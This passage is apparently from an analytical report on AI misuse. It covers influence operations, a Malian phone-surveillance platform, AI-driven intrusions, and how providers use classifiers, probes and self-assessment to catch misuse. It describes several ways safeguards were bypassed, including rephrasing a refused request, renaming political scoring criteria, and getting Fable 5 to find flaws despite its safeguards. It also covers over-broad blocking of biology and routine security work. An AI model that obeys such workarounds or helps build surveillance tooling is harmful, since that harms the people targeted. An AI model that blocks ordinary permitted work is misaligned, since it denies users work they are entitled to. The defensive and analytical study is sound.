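Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the spread of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six. The Russian operation with the fake research centre in Latin America, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", has the highest rating in the table below. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted.

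| Operation | What AI mainly produced | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan campaign praising a minister | Batches of 50 posts | Apparently no real people | One |
| Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| French agency's news sites | 8,913 or more articles | Little engagement | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 300 stories, with headlines and image descriptions | Matching videos on several channels, with no sign of spread beyond them | Three |
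| Russian-run fake expert institute | Promotional posts | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Scripts, stories and staff documents | Daily broadcasts and pickup by local news outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports | Prominent people, going by the scale's definition | Five |

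The Bangladeshi operation ranks above the French agency because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. It may still have had fewer viewers, because the categories do not measure audience size. But the table provides no evidence that more AI-generated content leads to a larger audience.

These low figures need some caution because some campaigns might have grown if Anthropic had not closed their accounts early, and because AI companies cannot see social media platforms' private data. High figures can be just as misleading, because views can be faked. A Turkish company used Claude to build a commercial platform for use in Malaysia. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts and let its operators set how many artificial views to give a target. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on a single politician's account.

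An accidental experiment gives better evidence of what determines reach. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

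OpenAI concludes that the difference was more likely due to the number of followers than to AI having written the text. Six tweets are a very small sample, and their wording was not identical, but differences in wording seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than two thousandfold. Persuasion trials don't measure whether a message would reach an audience, because researchers supply the readers.

### Borrowed audiences

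Operators who lack an audience can try to reach one by placing articles on news websites. OpenAI describes a user, probably in Russia, whose articles criticising the West appeared on African news websites. Many carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI could not establish that he existed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation had little success on social media, but its articles on news sites raised it to the lower end of Category Four. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in October worked in a similar way, and Bot Mutiny reports that the campaign placed almost 100 articles under invented names.

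In Anthropic's cases, operations reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed their material, because these outlets already broadcast to the public. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them seem independently confirmed. Another user, who worked for a Russian state broadcaster, produced headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for television. Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these texts went on air.

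In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station that investigators say the Wagner mercenary group created. The operator chose the topics and talking points, and Claude wrote the stories. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political scoring, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

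These results are weak evidence that AI makes propaganda more effective. A broadcaster has an audience whether a model or an employee writes the script, and Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. Claude mostly saved the operators labour, since one person could do the writing and translation work of several. The users worked as editors in an existing newsroom and used the model to help produce content, with little sign of it acting on its own.

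"Dark Clark" is an even clearer example of reach that did not depend on AI writing. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. They did use it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk, but the research centre's unwitting local employees produced much of what the centre published. The operators also claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. Such claims need outside confirmation, because people reporting to a superior have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

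AI had a similarly small part in the fake expert institute that OpenAI exposed in August. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Copying is free and gives a site real scholarship, which may be why the operators did not generate articles instead.

### A phone-surveillance platform in Mali

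Surveillance can harm people even if only a few officials see the results, and those people may never learn they were watched. The clearest case of AI being used to build a surveillance system is the platform a consultant made for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic believes that the consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, was working from a single Claude subscription.

The consultant set the requirements and used Claude for most of the engineering. The finished platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after a change of SIM card, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings from the data. It can also match people against the national biometric registry.

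An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from this part of the system and allowed it to keep data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so a dossier could lead to an arrest, though Anthropic does not report whether one has.

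Much of the work would have looked like normal software development, since banks use voice recognition and phone companies store call records. But the purpose of some features was fairly plain, unlike that of the dating app messages. A request to remove a warrant check from a tool that writes dossiers on phone users is hard to mistake for ordinary development. Anthropic does not mention Claude refusing any of the work.

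In this case, Claude wrote software that automates surveillance with a different model, running on the service's own computers. Claude did not produce bulk content or operate the surveillance itself. One engineer's project can affect almost everyone in the country who owns a phone, so the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of the harm.

Anthropic disrupted an operation in China in which Claude did part of the monitoring itself. The operator, probably a government contractor, gave Claude from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each one for political sensitivity, rewrote it in the government's preferred terms, and formatted the results as briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended action by particular ministries. The operation used Claude both to produce content in bulk and to automate work, although a few human analysts could have handled the volume.

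In a related case that needed far less automation, a student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first but complied when the student rephrased the request. The report named ten private citizens and sorted them into categories for police action, such as stopping them from submitting petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews, and monitoring their movements and communications.

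## How much automation adds

Claude was able to write the police student's weekly report, but at first it was unwilling to. Conversely, an agent may agree to run a whole operation and then do it badly. Anyone who wants to automate an operation needs a model that is willing, competent and cheaper than having people do the work.

### Will the model help?

Researchers test whether a model will give a single harmful answer by sending it forbidden requests and judging the replies. With an agent, they also need to check what it did, because it may agree to a task and then fail at it, or express disapproval of an email it has already sent.

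Benchmarks for agents supply simulated tools and check what the model does with them. AgentHarm (2025) has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories of harm. Its grading rules give partial credit for using the right tools in the right order, filling in sensible details and getting the expected result. OS-Harm (2025) tests agents that operate a computer. It covers deliberate misuse, malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and misbehaviour by the model.

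An AgentHarm score depends on both whether a model complies and how well it carries out the tasks. A model that refused everything would score close to zero, and so would one that complied but couldn't finish anything. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) gave the tasks to Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, in single prompts. It scored 35.1 out of 100, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from refusals and how much from errors.

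Both benchmarks mainly use one instruction per task, but people running real operations keep talking to the model. Talokar and colleagues found that agents completed substantially more illicit tasks over several turns of testing than after a single prompt.

Earlier studies found chatbots easier to misuse in languages with less training text. The agents showed no consistent pattern of this kind, perhaps because an agent has to be competent in a language to finish a job in it.

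OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count refusals rather than completed tasks, so they are not AgentHarm scores.

The same refusal rate affects single outputs and multi-step operations differently. Suppose each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through. Someone who needs one forbidden answer and tries ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting it. An operation that needs three such answers, with one try at each, would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of getting all three. Real attempts are not independent, though, and repeated attempts give the provider more chances to detect the misuse. Many steps in an operation also look too ordinary for a model to refuse.

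Refusals are less of an obstacle with some open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and notes that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

### Competence on cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network where the attacker already has a foothold. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of that model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

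AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range. AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps and chose not to plant any way to break in. The agents began with a network connection but no valid login. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure only the models' ability.

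| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

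Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. A more serious doubt is how closely the range resembles a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to an attack. It was small, with no cloud identity services and no real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the other hand, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

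Open-weight models were well behind closed ones in the joint British and American assessment, published in July. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. It did even worse on 41 exploitation tasks, where the most severe result was running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

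The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on scenarios that require a model to plan a whole attack, adapt, and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. Solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a model that can do almost every part of an attack could plausibly often fail to complete the whole attack.

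### Why long chains fail

For an agent that never corrects an error, the arithmetic of the earlier 20-step intrusion applies to any *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*:

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

If each step in a ten-step operation succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Improving each step by nine percentage points therefore raises the chance of finishing by more than 50 percentage points.

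The results on The Last Ones illustrate how a small difference in reliability per step can double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require about 98.4%, a difference of about two percentage points.

Noticing errors can help an agent as much as avoiding them. The table below compares ways of handling failed steps for an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time.

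| What the agent does | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 90% | 35% |
| Notices half its failures and retries once | 94.5% | 57% |
| Notices half its failures and retries without limit | 94.7% | 58% |
| Notices every failure and retries once | 99% | 90% |
| Notices every failure and retries up to twice | 99.9% | 99% |

Unlimited retries hardly help an agent that overlooks half its failures, because any failure it overlooks still ruins the operation. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, notices every failure and retries once does as well as one that gets each step right 99% of the time and never retries.

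In real intrusions, a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, and each failure may alert the defenders. But an agent may find a way round a step it cannot complete.

A low success rate matters less to attackers who can skip difficult targets. With a 35% success rate, a criminal who will take anybody's data can try a hundred companies and expect to get into 35 of them.

### Time horizons

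Another way to measure competence is by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Its November 2025 estimate had been a doubling every 8 months, or nearly threefold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

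By then the tests had become too easy for precise measurement. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process in order to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The expert times are also rough, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

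A separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found a slightly slower trend. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the doubling time has been 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours 50% of the time, which is a more lenient standard than AISI's. If errors occur at a steady rate, three hours at 50% reliability is equivalent to about 58 minutes at 80%.

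Both studies predate the models that solved Zero Energy, so the time horizons they report are too short for the best current models. However, AISI's tasks are self-contained puzzles that cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. A model that can do 12 hours of expert work on such a puzzle will not necessarily manage an intrusion that would take an expert 12 hours.

### When a scheme starts to pay

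Even a highly competent agent is of little use to a criminal if the scheme loses money. A simple model of the economics is:

profit per target = success rate × value − cost per target

The man who sells fake hygiene certificates has the same invented success rates as before: 1% for a letter he writes himself, 3% for one adapted from the web and 3.5% for one written by an assistant. In this example, he charges $100, and each letter costs him $3.20 in postage, printing and time.

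| Letter | Expected income per restaurant | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own | $1.00 | $3.20 | −$2.20 |
| Adapted from the web | $3.00 | $3.20 | −$0.20 |
| Written by an assistant | $3.50 | $3.20 | $0.30 |

Better content makes this scheme profitable, but only barely. If a letter cost $2.90, the web reminder would be profitable too, and if it cost $3.60, nothing would be.

Now suppose he raises the fee to $400 and owners insist on a long email discussion before they pay. A hired worker costs $30 per restaurant and persuades 5% of the owners. AI-written scripts would raise that to 6%. An agent that handles the emails by itself persuades only 4%, but costs $2 per restaurant.

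| Who handles the emails | Expected income per restaurant | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | $20 | $30 | −$10 |
| Hired worker with AI-written scripts | $24 | $30 | −$6 |
| Agent | $16 | $2 | $14 |

In this case, the worker would have to persuade more than 7.5% of the owners to break even, so better writing alone is not enough. The agent makes the scheme profitable because its labour is cheaper, even though it is worse at the job than the worker. Researchers who measured only persuasiveness would conclude that the agent added nothing.

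Anthropic similarly argues that autonomy lowers an attacker's costs for intrusions while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile.

A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Even at $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, an attacker who succeeded once in ten runs would spend $1,680 on the model per success. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 generally demanded at least $75,000. Model fees are therefore unlikely to deter anyone from extorting a company. This comparison leaves out the cost of setting up the operation, the difficulty of collecting a ransom and the risk of prison.

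### The ShinyHunters affiliates

If agents matter because they provide cheap labour, criminals who use them should search more widely and pursue less promising targets. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that Anthropic calls GTG-50014 partly fit this prediction.

One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Most of the apps presumably contained nothing useful, but a search with a tiny success rate can still be worthwhile if each attempt takes almost no effort. The search and a second collection of stolen credentials gave the affiliate a way into most of the organisations that Anthropic confirmed as this person's victims. But conventional software can also search apps for passwords, so this part of the operation provides little evidence of what AI added.

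The agents' contribution is clearer after the attackers gained access. In one intrusion, a single stolen developer credential led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, at a business software company, bulk data theft followed first access within hours.

A different affiliate broke into an online software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password. The tokens covered more than 40 organisations and were copied in about 34 hours, an average of one set a minute. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all the work.

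This speed lowers the cost per target, as the model predicts. But the number of victims also depended on whom the affiliates attacked. One break-in at a software provider that holds the data of 200 customers yields 200 victims, whether a person or an agent does the work. In the equation, that is an increase in value that AI did not cause.

The affiliates also saved money by stealing AI keys. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Because the models cost little, the disguise the key gave them may have mattered more to them than the savings.

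The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic gives no total for the ransoms the affiliates collected, so nobody can calculate a profit per target from this case.

### One hacktivist and 42 targets

GTG-50029 is better evidence of what automation can do for one person. In spring 2026, this French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14.

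The campaign required several different skills. In a single session, the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. Agents also extracted about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, and some of them revealed people's political opinions.

The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows of other leaked data, including health identifiers, and published it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted software engineering used for a mass attack on privacy.

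The operation's value was political, so the equation cannot give a profit in dollars. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so the hacktivist mainly spent time rather than money. A small group of skilled people could probably have done the same work, but they would have had to find each other and agree on the political cause.

The hacktivist breached a larger share of targets than GTG-1002, the suspected state group that breached a handful of roughly 30. But a think tank's website is probably much easier to break into than a large technology company, so the two success rates aren't a fair measure of skill.

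### The missing comparison

Nobody knows how many of the fourteen breaches the hacktivist would have managed without AI, so the total doesn't show how much Claude added. Claude's contribution could range from small, if the hacktivist would have managed 12 without AI, to very large, if they would have managed only 2.

The ShinyHunters cases have the same problem. The collective was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic does not report how long similar intrusions took its members without AI. It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed to the apparent speed of taking over a company's cloud systems in three hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that no comparable human-paced baseline is available, and no common measure of the speed of attack and defence.

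AISI's ranges measure what a model can do alone, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A better experiment would give half of a group of hackers an agent and the other half their usual tools, then compare how far each half got on the same network. It would resemble the laboratory trial with biology novices.

Anthropic's cases look stronger than they are because its report was unlikely to include attackers whose agents made no progress. If a hundred people had attempted what GTG-50029 did and 99 had failed, the published case would look much the same. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, only 6.5% used a model to move through a network after breaking in.

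The details are also hard to check, because Anthropic is the only source for most of them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the same Russian spies, Chinese students, ShinyHunters affiliates and hacktivist, but takes the details from Anthropic's report. Readers who see the cases in several places may think that several people have confirmed them.

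Some evidence now comes from outside the AI companies. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent systems originally intended for security testing.

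The NCSC does not sell AI models and hears directly from victims, so its announcement is useful corroboration. But more attacks with AI do not necessarily mean more attacks in total, because some attackers may have switched from older tools. The new systems are also not stealthy, which makes their share of all attacks look larger than it is.

### The sceptical case

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Anthropic and the NCSC themselves. Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. Even the WordPress exploit was a new example of a familiar kind of attack. The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the incidents it had seen, and said the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". Yet it also said the same systems gave "an uplift in capability".

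Both statements make sense if they refer to different things. The systems do not give a competent attacker a technique that was previously out of reach, but they work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run on a large scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. Under the cost model, automation can matter even when the techniques are familiar, because making an old technique cheaper can make it worthwhile.

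A stronger objection is that the tasks people keep for themselves, such as choosing targets and collecting the money, limit how much automation can add. Suppose an extortion takes 100 hours of work, including 20 hours of decisions and negotiations that the criminal will not delegate. If agents did the other 80 hours instantly and for free, he could carry out at most five times as many extortions. Criminals could raise this limit by delegating more, as the extortionist in 2025 did when he had Claude help set the ransoms, but they would then have to trust the model's judgment about their victims.

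The sceptics are also right that more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more severe, since people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Autonomy has more effect on how many attacks one person can carry out.

That number matters most to organisations with weak security that attackers have so far ignored. A small company that never changed an exposed password may have been safe for years because nobody thought it worth an afternoon's work to look. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November that the danger had grown because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale, and "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

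## Detecting misuse in a single exchange

Good security practice helps an organisation once an attacker has targeted it, but the model's provider can act earlier, before the user receives a reply. Providers usually run several checks on an exchange, which differ in what information they use and how much they cost to run.

### One request, step by step

When someone asks an assistant how to make a chemical weapon, the first safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to decline such requests. Declining takes almost no extra computation, because the model would have to write a reply anyway. The model can consider the whole conversation, but the user wrote half of it and may have lied. GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help with their intrusions by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms.

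Providers therefore add classifiers, which score text rather than hold a conversation that a user could steer. Request classifiers run before the model replies, while reply classifiers run as it writes and can stop a harmful answer partway through. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations (about 19) and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

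A reply can look innocent to a classifier that can't see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces a pair of classifiers with one that scores the reply in light of the request. Testers seeking weapons information found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the new classifier. The rate fell by about half, although two jailbreaks are too few for a precise estimate. The new classifier also used 50% more compute.

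Probes are much cheaper. As a model processes text, it produces a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight that it has learned from examples, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

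One odd word can make a probe's score jump, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Harmful replies can also begin harmlessly, and if training treated every word of such a reply as harmful, the probe would learn to flag ordinary introductions. The researchers largely avoided this by giving the most weight to the passages that the probe scored highest for harm.

In their final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier. The final decision depends on both scores. Combining the methods works better than using either alone because probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes. According to SC Media, the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, use the same two stages. OpenAI's similar system starts with a fast classifier that only has to determine whether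 an exchange is about a sensitive subject such as biology.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model instead. This frustrates honest users less than an outright refusal would, and it gives malicious users less help than they would get from Fable 5.

The last check comes after the reply. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe giving Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude records whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system still has the processed conversation in memory.

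Self-assessment could help in cases like the dating studio's, where Claude's reasoning sometimes recognised the harm but Claude stayed in character. A separate assessment gives the model a way to report a problem even when it did not refuse. It would not help with the many conversations in which nothing seemed wrong, and a model that a user deceived during the conversation may well still be deceived when it makes the assessment.

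### Reading the figures

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of their safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older classifiers | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older request and reply classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
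| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the model's. If those classifiers added about as much to the model's compute as the 2025 version did, the newest system would add less than 1%.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It includes any justified refusals, so at most one query in 2,000 was wrongly refused. The average is low partly because most people never ask about anything close to these weapons. A virologist would presumably trigger the classifiers far more often.

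Catch rates are harder to establish because nobody can count the harmful requests that went unnoticed, so researchers test systems on known attacks. With the best probe, roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 collected jailbreak attempts succeeded, but a new attack may work better than these. Testers found one serious jailbreak of the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and none found a method that worked on all eight target questions. Experts from outside the testing programme did find such methods against the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

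Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss.

Harmless conversations greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 1,000 in a million conversations were harmful (an invented proportion), self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. Blocking every flagged conversation would block about 13 harmless ones for each harmful one. The method is still useful for choosing which conversations people should review, especially because it ranks them by priority. Anthropic says that since June the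 method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify.

A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Test results for the classifiers do not reveal gaps of this kind.

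### The price of a wide safety margin

A provider can catch more misuse by blocking more requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" and made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial, because a session may contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects.

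The average also hid large differences between users. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reported that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for professional research.

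Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it and the less restricted Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including one from another American company and one from China, could find the same flaws.

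Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That rate covers only one technique, which the trainers already knew about, and the classifier causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are also set cautiously. According to Anthropic, they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

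### Where the content is enough

Checking single exchanges works best when the content itself is prohibited. Hardly anyone has a good reason to want complete instructions for a chemical weapon, so a classifier can block them regardless of who is asking. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that its classifiers "robustly guard content in domains that they have been designed to restrict".

Its evidence comes from two of the five biological cases. In one, the classifiers blocked every exchange about a grant application for making a virus more dangerous, and in the other they confined a researcher to weaker models. The cases support the claim reasonably well, but Anthropic detected both, and a request that got past the classifiers and the investigators would not be among them. Claude later gave editorial help with the blocked project's research output, so blocking the most dangerous requests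 did not keep the model out of the project entirely.

The two cases involving venoms and toxins went largely unimpeded, and Anthropic says this was by design. It built the classifier to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons, whereas these scientists were studying new compounds.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Cybersecurity has an especially large number of dual-use requests. A hotel chain's security team may ask a model to test whether a flaw in the booking system would let someone in, and a burglar of guest records could send exactly the same words. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers for Fable 5 were supposed to distinguish:

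| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
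| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some routine defensive work, such as testing whether a program can avoid detection. Anthropic prohibits this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders. For penetration testing, Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier cannot reliably determine either from the text of a request.

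In practice, the boundaries between the categories were not very precise. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests of Fable 5, the system automatically sent routine incident response and basic forensics work to the weaker model. Incident response is in the category that Anthropic did not intend to block. These were one person's early tests, but they suggest that the classifiers were reacting partly to the subject of cybersecurity and not only to signs of an attack.

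These classifiers cover fraud only when it involves a cyber element such as malware, so the request for a restaurant owner's payment reminder is outside their scope.

People can also split a harmful task into several requests that are each acceptable, so providers monitor whole sessions and accounts as well.

### Harmless tasks, harmful material

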